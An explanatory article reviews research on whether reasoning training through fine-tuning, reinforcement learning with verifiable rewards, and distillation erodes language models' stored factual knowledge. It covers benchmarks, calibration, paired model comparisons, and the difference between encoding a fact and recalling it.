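# What factual knowledge language models lose when they are trained for reasoning

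## How models store facts, how they are trained to reason, and what "losing" a fact can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. The result is a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Post-training can turn a base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and answers straight away, or a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

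Training for reasoning has made models far better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about how it affects the facts models learned in pretraining. Some think it gradually erases those facts, especially rare ones. Others think the facts remain stored and become easier to retrieve. Still others think the models know as much as before but guess more often. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly due to the word "lose", which can mean several different things.

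### Facts in the weights

A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. For example, it can continue "Dante was born in" more accurately if its weights favour "Florence". The facts that a model can produce from its weights, without a search engine or a supplied document, are its parametric knowledge. Researchers measure it with closed-book questions, in which the model is given only the question. The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020).

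*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) shows that this knowledge comes from the training text. A three-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text answered 40.3% of the questions in LAMA, a test of simple facts, while a matching model trained on anonymised text answered 3.8%.

A few facts appear on thousands of web pages, but most appear on only a handful, and these rare facts are called the long tail. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) took trivia questions and counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each one (Dante and Florence, for example). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand. The count is rough, because a hand check found that only a third of the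 documents contained enough information to answer the question. But noise of this kind would more likely weaken the link between document count and accuracy than create it.

Human annotators who had the relevant text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. To test causation directly, the team deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus in all, and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. It had little room to fall on questions with few, because the original model had already done so badly on them.

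Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, found the same trend in small models whose entire pretraining corpus is public. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appear in more than fifty documents as for those that appear in one to five. Their smallest model, at about 560 million parameters, showed no such trend, but it answered almost nothing correctly.

Larger models now do better on obscure facts, although early studies found little benefit from size. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested models ranging from 6 billion parameters up to GPT-3, and all of them scored between 15% and 19% on its 4,000 least popular questions. The larger models had improved almost entirely on popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that competitive accuracy on rare questions might take a quadrillion parameters, a forecast that now looks far too high. In *Blind Men and the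 Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) put 1,094 questions to 32 models, drawing the questions from web pages that standard quality filters throw out. The strongest models failed outright on only 2–3%, while models under ten billion parameters failed on roughly 40–80%. The questions are easier than their origin suggests. Each has at least two accepted answers because the sources disagree, and giving one of them is enough to avoid a failure. One question also asks about a very well-known person, Mother Teresa, whose date of birth is widely published. Even so, the large models did far better than the small ones.

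Rare facts are easier to lose because the size of the expected update that a fact receives in pretraining is proportional to how often the fact appears. A rare fact therefore gets few updates, and later updates from more common material can overwrite them (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*). A rare fact can also be lost when the model generates text. The model picks each token from a list of probabilities, and common sampling settings cut off the unlikely end of the list, where an obscure person's name may be.

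A model encodes a fact if its weights store it, and recalls the fact if it produces it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that in frontier models, popular and rare facts differ by only a few percentage points in encoding but often by more than 25 in recall.

### Three routes to a reasoning model

Developers turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model with two techniques, together or separately.

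Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers that the developer has collected for a set of prompts. Training raises the probability of each token in those answers, using the same calculation as pretraining but on different text.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works on the model's own attempts. The model tries a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, attempt *i* earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and its weight in the update is

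$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, there is no correct answer to reinforce. This kind of training is on-policy, which means the model learns only from text it has just written.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, documented all three routes in unusual detail, so DeepSeek's models make a good worked example.

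SFT followed by RLVR is the dominant recipe, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek-R1 went through it twice. The team first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and ran RLVR on the result. They then used that model to generate a much larger set of examples, fine-tuned the original base model on those, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

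The larger set has 804,745 examples, of which 49% are mathematics, 26% code, 22% general material and the rest science and logic. Because a worked proof is much longer than a chat reply, mathematics and code supply about 92% of the tokens and general material about 6%, based on the paper's average lengths. That 6% includes writing, translation and role play as well as factual questions.

The prompts for reinforcement learning are a little more varied: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 15,000 in logic, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 66,000 general ones. For the general prompts, a second model scored the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, not specifically for factual accuracy. The science questions require facts, mostly from chemistry and biology, but very little in the prompts would reinforce a model's knowledge of obscure facts such as a minor painter's birthday.

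DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the base model, without SFT, using mathematics, code and logic problems. During 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek brought SFT back for R1. RLVR alone gives the model only a score, never a reference answer written by anyone else, so it has hardly any way to add new facts. Any harm to old facts would be a side effect of changing the weights for other reasons.

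Distillation alone means SFT on the reasoning traces of a stronger model, with no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 or so examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that these students did better than small models that the company had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion students started from Qwen2.5-Math, which was already specialised in mathematics. The difference between the 7-billion student and the general-purpose Qwen model of the same size therefore reflects both the earlier training in mathematics and the distillation.

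### Four things that "loss" can mean

In an invented example, a surveyor named Ilse Varnholt designed the clock tower of a town called Brannsted in 1911, and five web pages mention this. Before reasoning training, a model names Varnholt when asked who designed the tower. It gives its confidence as 80% and gets about 80% of such questions right.

One possibility is that, after the model is trained to reason, its weights no longer hold the fact. It then names Karl Lindqvist, a plausible architect who had nothing to do with the tower, and no rewording, hint or repeated asking gets it to answer Varnholt.

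Another meaning is that the fact is still in the weights, but the model doesn't give it when asked. The model again answers Lindqvist, but when given the opening of an encyclopedia article on Brannsted, it continues with Varnholt's name. Calderon and colleagues use roughly this kind of prompt to test whether a fact is encoded.

In both cases, a benchmark shows only that the model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly after it. Researchers call this forgetting, but the term describes a change in the score, not necessarily in the weights. Calderon and colleagues stress that accuracy cannot separate the two failures, even though they call for different repairs. A fact that was never encoded, or that training has erased, has to come from more pretraining or from a document. A fact that is merely out of reach may need only a better prompt, more time to think or further post-training.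 Multiple-choice scores are also harder to interpret, because a model with no trace of Varnholt will still pick the name one time in four by guessing. Careful studies correct for this.

The third kind of loss concerns when a model answers and when it abstains, that is, says that it does not know. Suppose a model never had the fact and abstained before training, but now answers "Karl Lindqvist". This is a hallucination, a false statement given as fact. Users are worse off, but accuracy on the question is still zero. Conversely, a model may have the fact and be able to produce it but start to abstain after training, and its accuracy then drops just as it would if the fact were gone.

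Finally, a model's stated confidence can stop matching its accuracy. The model still answers "Varnholt" and still gets 80% of such questions right, but it now reports 99% confidence in all of them. Anyone who uses the stated confidence to decide which answers to check will check too few.

### The tests and two measures

Studies in this area often use four collections of closed-book questions. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-and-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google Search. Closed-book tests use a version of it from *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019), which keeps the questions with short answers and drops the accompanying documents. PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, has 14,000 questions generated from the public database Wikidata, and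 measures the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. SimpleQA, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong.

These tests differ in difficulty and coverage. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes TriviaQA and Natural Questions as too easy to tell leading models apart, and SimpleQA as mostly about long-tail facts. It also reports that SimpleQA overrepresents some topics, with 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and provides a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Some PopQA answers are easy to guess because a person's name often suggests their country.

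Unlike the plain accuracy tests, SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which makes part of the third kind of loss visible. In the results of Wei and colleagues, the instruct model GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model o1-mini had similar accuracy, at 8.6% and 8.1%. But GPT-4o-mini declined 0.9% of the questions and o1-mini declined 28.5%, so GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers to 90.5% and o1-mini to 63.4%.

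The percentage correct alone can be a poor measure of which facts a model stores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 17.8% on SimpleQA after its first, small round of SFT and 28.2% after the RLVR that followed. Reasoning problems do not contain the answers to obscure trivia, so the model probably already stored most of the facts behind that ten-point gain. Before RLVR, it either could not retrieve them or declined questions it could have answered, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

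Repeated sampling gets a bit further. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose the model names Varnholt in one try out of five. Its pass@1 is 20%, and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The model still has the fact but usually fails to recall it. On a whole test, a model that always gets the same half of the questions right scores 50% at every *k*, while a model that has an even chance on each question scores 50% at *k* = 1 and 99.9% at *k* = 10. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on reasoning problems in which base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions once *k* is large, so RLVR seems to have raised the probability of answers the base models could already produce. Guessing also raises pass@*k*. If the question asked for the colour of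 the tower and the model picked at random from eight colours, its pass@10 would be 74%.

For the match between confidence and accuracy, which is called calibration, the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Confidence can be the percentage that the model states, or the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. A well-calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers to which it gives 75% confidence. To compute ECE, researchers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

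$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Say a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right, a gap of 0.15. It gives 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 22 (55%) right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the questions, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

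A model can have a low ECE and still know little. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the models with almost no stored facts had a lower ECE than ordinary ones when both answered from supplied text (0.091 against 0.128). A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps identify its wrong answers. A model that reports 65% confidence on every question and gets 65% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

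## The case that reasoning training erodes factual knowledge

Reasoning training changes the same weights that store a model's factual knowledge, and nothing in the training protects that knowledge. Each update, mostly on mathematics and code, makes the model a little better at those subjects but shifts weights that may also help to encode facts about people, battles and buildings. The model should lose rare facts first, because pretraining reinforced them least, and keep facts that appear on thousands of web pages. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting for this kind of damage, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one.

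If reasoning training erodes factual knowledge, a reasoning model should answer fewer closed-book questions correctly than the model it was trained from. The loss should be largest for obscure facts and greater in models whose weights changed more during training.

### Twelve pairs of models

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the broadest early test. It compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and grouped the pairs by how the reasoning model was trained. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers. The figures below are the percentages of questions each model in a pair answered correctly, with the non-reasoning model first.

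| Route | Counterpart → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RLVR | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RLVR alone | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
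| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
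| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models that went through both stages beat their counterparts. Most of the models that went through only one stage did worse, some much worse. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost a quarter of its TriviaQA score after distillation, and MiMo-7B lost two thirds after RLVR alone.

The distilled models also tended to lose accuracy on harder questions, as we would expect if reasoning training erodes factual knowledge. Four of the five lost between 23% and 46% of their SimpleQA score, and two of those four improved slightly on TriviaQA, which has much easier questions. The clearest case is the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which gained a point on TriviaQA but got about 216 fewer SimpleQA questions right.

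Yao and colleagues reported only the share of correct answers on SimpleQA, though, so some of the lost points may be questions that the models declined to answer. The RLVR-only models also don't fit the prediction about rare facts very well. DeepMath-Zero, for example, lost 20 points on the easy test and none on the hard one.

### Which pairs are really before and after

Yao and colleagues lacked the resources to train large models, so they used released ones, and several of their pairs do not compare a model with its own starting point. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model and gave V3 its own post-training. The two Qwen3-32B scores come from the same weights with reasoning mode off and on, so they show that writing a chain of thought helps that model answer, but not how training changed its factual knowledge. The same limit applies to the finding in *DeepSeek-V4*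 (2026) that newer DeepSeek models score better on knowledge tests when they are allowed more reasoning. GLM-4-9B is also a stand-in, because the developer had not released the actual base model.

This weakens the evidence for gains more than the evidence for losses. The table compares all three RLVR-only models with their actual starting points, and it does the same for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, according to the list of starting models in *DeepSeek-R1*. The largest losses therefore come from true before-and-after comparisons, but three of the four gains do not. The main evidence that SFT followed by RLVR protects factual knowledge is GLM-Z1-32B, which gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.6 on SimpleQA. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the 0.6-point gain could easily be chance.

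DeepSeek's own scores are hard to reconcile with a general rule that RLVR without SFT makes a model lose factual knowledge. R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, about the same as the finished R1 (30.1%) and higher than V3 (24.9%). These models all descend from one base model, but the scores don't measure how much any of them gained or lost relative to it. Size may matter, since R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters and the three RLVR-only models in the table have 7 to 32 billion.

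R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA, below V3's 68.0%. An intermediate version of R1 scored 66.9% before the last round of reinforcement learning. That round added rewards for harmlessness, so refusals may explain some of the drop.

The prompts may also have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Base models often need a few worked examples before they will answer in the right format, so Yao and colleagues gave them three, and gave the reasoning models the same three to keep the comparison fair. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that worked examples consistently make R1 perform worse. If other reasoning models react the same way, part of their loss comes from the prompt. The effect cannot be overwhelming, because R1 itself came out ahead with these prompts.

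### Wrong answers that don't come from missing facts

Yao and colleagues then examined the reasoning models' errors and found two behaviours that never appeared in the two non-reasoning models they checked.

One is repetition, where the model restates the same faulty idea in slightly different words until it reaches its length limit and never gives an answer. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about fear, DeepMath-Zero kept producing variations on "Life is a game of fear". The other is a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer, where the model has plainly not lost the fact but still answers incorrectly. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model settled on the reference answer, Freddie Keppard, in its reasoning but then answered "Fred Hager".

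Among DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA, 14.7% involved repetition and 4.3% a mismatch. For GLM-Z1-32B, which had both training stages, the figures were 5.8% and 1.0%. For a distilled Qwen model, they were 17.9% and 1.7%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this was the 7-billion-parameter or the 32-billion-parameter version.

These rates limit how much of the loss the two behaviours can explain. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA wrong, and 19% of that is about 12.5% of all the questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, the behaviours would account for only 12.5 of the 20 points it lost. At least seven or eight points must have another cause, which could be forgetting or a poor search of the model's own memory. Yao and colleagues suspect that distillation teaches a model to imitate the form of reasoning without searching its memory,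 and *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models do not reason their way to stored facts as well as they could.

### Confidence, hidden states and the size of the change

The same study tested whether the models' confidence still matched their accuracy. The team measured confidence by how far a model's ten answers to each TriviaQA question agreed. The expected calibration error improved for GLM-Z1-32B, from 0.146 to 0.120. It got worse for three models that had only one stage of training:

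- DeepMath-Zero went from 0.114 to 0.156.
- Qwen3-14B went from 0.110 to 0.183.
- R1-Distill-Qwen-14B went from 0.112 to 0.127.

Yao and colleagues link worse calibration to hallucination, but calibration worsened most in Qwen3-14B, whose TriviaQA accuracy went up. Agreement among its ten answers to each question presumably rose more than accuracy did. So worse calibration doesn't by itself show that a model has lost facts.

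Yao and colleagues next tested whether the models still carried the uncertainty internally, even if their answers no longer showed it. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly from its internal activations at the end of the question. They reported that the probes became less accurate after RLVR alone or distillation alone, and concluded that these models had partly lost the information.

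Their figures can't support that conclusion. In the May 2025 version of the paper, nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical, to the decimal, to the models' TriviaQA accuracies. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, for example, answers 15.5% of TriviaQA correctly, so a probe that predicted "wrong" every time would be accurate 84.5% of the time, but the table lists the probe's accuracy as 15.5%. Either the TriviaQA scores ended up in the wrong table or the probe predicted "right" for nearly everything. In both cases, the experiment doesn't show whether the models still encode their uncertainty.

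The most useful check on the erosion argument is to compare the models' weights. Yao and colleagues measured how far the average weight in each of four models had moved from its value in the base model.

| Reasoning model | Average change per weight (× 10⁻²) | Change on TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero | 0.0040 | −20.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.1590 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.3374 | −5.7 |
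| GLM-Z1-32B | 1.1529 | +2.7 |

DeepMath-Zero barely changed during reasoning training but lost 20 points, while GLM-Z1-32B changed almost 290 times as much and lost nothing. If reasoning training destroyed facts simply by overwriting them, the model that changed most should have lost most.

That is good evidence against the crudest version of the argument, but it doesn't rule out subtler ones. We can't tell from an average which weights changed, and a small change to weights that facts depend on could do more harm than a large one spread over weights that matter little for facts. The evidence also comes from only four models, each trained with a different recipe. The paper states in its discussion that the size of the change cannot explain the hallucinations, but suggests in its conclusion that unusually small updates might.

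### Tests of truthfulness

In the same month, Li and Ng (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, which also covered the full SFT-and-RLVR route. They used three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 similar questions in Chinese. In the part of HaluEval that they used, the model has to pick the true answer to a question from two candidates.

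DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests, with 45.2% against 53.0% on TruthfulQA, 51.8% against 70.6% on HaluEval and 51.1% against 59.1% on HalluQA. Small distilled models did far worse. The 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen scored 6.9% on TruthfulQA, against 36.7% for the instruct model it was compared with. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test. Hu and colleagues, whose team includes Yao, compare the two studies and treat the effect of the full pipeline as an open question.

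These results are weaker evidence for erosion than they appear. HaluEval offers two choices, so a model with no knowledge should score about 50%. The distilled models scored between 11.6% and 33.5%, which is too far below chance for forgetting alone to explain. Either these models systematically preferred the false answer, or they often failed to give a usable one. If the 7-billion-parameter model picked at random whenever it did choose, its 11.6% would mean it made a valid choice on only about 23% of the questions.

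The test settings may have contributed to these results. Li and Ng sampled every model at a temperature of 1.0, which produces unlikely words more often than the 0.6 DeepSeek used in its own evaluations. They also compared the distilled models with instruct models, not with the models from which the distilled ones were trained. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model, for instance, was trained from a mathematics-specialised Qwen model.

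Li and Ng attributed R1's errors to how it reasoned and answered, not to missing facts. They examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of the errors came from a false step in the reasoning. The next most common problem was correct reasoning followed by an answer that didn't match it. In other cases R1 reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and rejected it.

### What outcome-only rewards teach

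Li and Ng trace these errors to a reward that depends only on the final answer. They make a mathematical argument that this encourages hallucination. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and each success pushes the weights by an amount *g*. On a simple version of the algorithm, failures push them by nothing. The average push is then *pg*, with a standard deviation of $g\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the ratio of noise to signal is

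$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

When the model succeeds once in 100 tries, the ratio is about 10. Training on hard problems therefore consists of long stretches with no reward and occasional large updates. The model also has to vary its attempts to find the rare right answers, so it makes more wild guesses. If it has settled on one wrong answer, it never gets a reward on that problem, so nothing in the training moves it off that answer.

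The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't quite establish the conclusion. The last step explains why an error would persist, but not why a model that used to be right would become wrong. The argument also doesn't match the data, because the worst results in the study came from distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning. At most, they learned flawed patterns from R1's reasoning traces.

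In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (November 2026), Atmakuru and Goyal tested the idea more directly. They trained six open models with outcome-only rewards on factual questions and tracked individual false statements through the training. In their illustration, a model is asked to name a mountain. Its reasoning suggests that Mount Everest might be in Arizona, then rejects the suggestion and reaches the right answer. The reward applies to the whole attempt, including the false suggestion about Arizona.

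To test whether the models learned such statements, the researchers turned each one into a multiple-choice question and tested the models at later points in training. The models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to pick a false statement from a rewarded attempt. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. The models absorbed false statements they had retracted about as strongly as those they had not. The effect lasted through a second round of training, and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced it only slightly.

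The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, which is consistent with how the reward works. When only one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of about 3.9 in the update, compared with about 0.26 for each successful attempt when 15 succeed. A false remark in a lone success is therefore reinforced about 15 times as strongly as it would be in one of 15 successes.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models falsehoods, but it is less clear how far it supports the claim that reasoning training erodes factual knowledge. As Atmakuru and Goyal point out, picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. Their training also used factual questions, whereas RLVR mostly uses mathematics and code, where the reasoning mentions far fewer facts about the world. And while the models were learning false facts, they were also getting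 better at recalling true ones, with accuracy on held-out TriviaQA questions rising by about 3 points over the two rounds.

### Rewarding true steps

If the trouble is that nobody checks the reasoning, the obvious remedy is to check it. Li and Ng split each attempt into sentences and had a separate model compare every sentence with relevant Wikipedia text. A sentence scores $f_j = 1$ if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 if it is neutral, as "Wait, let me think" would be. The reward for an attempt with *N* sentences becomes

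$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

An attempt with the right answer, two supported sentences, one neutral one and one false one would earn 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. The method then adjusts the update for each sentence separately. In an attempt that scored above its group's average, training makes the true sentences more likely and the false one less likely. In a below-average attempt, it still makes the true sentences more likely.

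One study trained three small models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that came with evidence. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. Ordinary answer-only training on the same data produced lower scores on MATH-500 and HaluEval.

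Part of the improvement on HaluEval may come from learning how to do the task, since the model started at chance. The training run was also small compared with that of a model like R1, and its reasoning traces were short. Still, the model roughly doubled its mathematics score while becoming more truthful, so reasoning can improve without making a model less accurate about facts.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner before-and-after test of reinforcement learning alone. They rewarded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for answering factual questions correctly with no chain of thought, and removed from the test any fact that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA and by 5 to 8 on PopQA, but hardly changed on SimpleQA. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to erode factual knowledge, at least when the reward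 is for facts. The RLVR-only models that did so badly in the 2025 comparison had been rewarded for other things.

No study has yet isolated the trade-off that the erosion argument predicts. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources for a case in which one specified change, with everything else held equal, improved a model's reasoning and made it less factually reliable. They found none. They object that the data, rewards and training algorithm all varied together in the twelve pairs, and that the study did not separately measure how much the reasoning had improved. They add that the lack of proof for a trade-off does not prove that no harm occurs.

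The scores did fall, although that objection limits what anyone can say about why. The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 63.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly before distillation and 47.2% after it, which is a direct comparison of the same model. But the erosion argument holds only if the weights have lost the facts behind that 16-point drop, and a closed-book score cannot show that.

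## The case that the facts remain and reasoning makes them easier to reach

Several research groups argue that when the strongest models get a fact wrong, they have usually stored it but failed to recall it, and that reasoning is one of the best ways to improve recall. On this view, reasoning training makes a model better at recalling facts and leaves its stored knowledge mostly unchanged.

If that is right, a helpful context should let a model recall many facts it misses when given only the question. Thinking before answering should help mostly with those facts and much less with facts the model never stored. Training should also be able to raise a model's score on factual questions without showing it the answers.

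### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to test encoding and recall separately. It has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

To test whether a model encodes this fact, the researchers give it the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and let it continue. A chat model might continue in some other sensible way, so they also try the same text followed by a direct question about the bassist. The model responds eight times to each prompt, and it counts as encoding the fact if more than half of its gradable answers to either prompt are right. The researchers turn thinking off to make it harder for the model to work out the answer from other facts.

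The recall test has four questions and no article text. Two ask for the bassist, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with members of Friends Again. The model has to pass all four.

The team ran 13 models with and without thinking. The table gives the results for five of them, as percentages of all the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
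|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 26–34%. Thinking reduces that to 11–12%. Across all the models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts they encode but can't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they don't encode.

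That difference is the best evidence that thinking helps a model find stored facts. Calderon and colleagues also considered whether thinking just makes answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often by luck. That would make the models right at least once in eight tries more often, but it would not make them more consistent, as the models trained to think became. It is harder to rule out that they inferred some answers from other facts, although each question needs only one fact.

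Thinking helps more with rare facts than with popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones, which cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

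This weakens one argument for erosion, that most distilled models lost a larger share of their score on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA. Rare facts are also the hardest to recall, so damage to recall alone might have produced the same pattern.

The gap between encoding and recall depends partly on the scoring. A model is counted as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as recalling it only if it answers four questions correctly, two in each direction. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered both forward questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Ordinary benchmarks use one question in one direction. Scoring only the forward questions is closer to that standard, and it lowers the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall from about 35% to about 17%.

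The encoding test may also slightly overstate how many facts the models have encoded, because about a hundred words of an article narrow down the possible answers and a large model is good at guessing from context. The researchers screened out answers that looked easy to guess, and the smallest Gemma model passed on only 14% of the facts, so the context alone rarely reveals the answer. A more important limit is that every fact comes from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, so the 95–98% figure is weak evidence about facts that appear only on a few obscure web pages.

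WikiProfile tests GPT-4.1, which has no special training to think, and GPT-5, which does. This is fairly close to comparing one model before and after reasoning training, which WikiProfile doesn't do for any model. The two models encode about the same number of facts, but GPT-4.1 recalls four points more than GPT-5 with thinking off and seven points less with thinking on. We would see this pattern if reasoning training made some facts harder to recall directly but easier to recall with thinking. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so this is only weak evidence.

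The Gemma models had no special training to think, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. Three of the four then got the right answer at least once on more questions, but gave it less consistently. The improvement in recall may therefore depend on training a model to think, not just on asking it to. The researchers call this pattern only suggestive, because the model families also differ in size, data and other training.

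### Why thinking helps when there is nothing to work out

Reasoning helps models recall facts such as the year of an award, which is surprising because remembering them doesn't take a chain of logical steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, in which reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. They sampled 100 answers from each model to each of 2,000 questions, half from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates.

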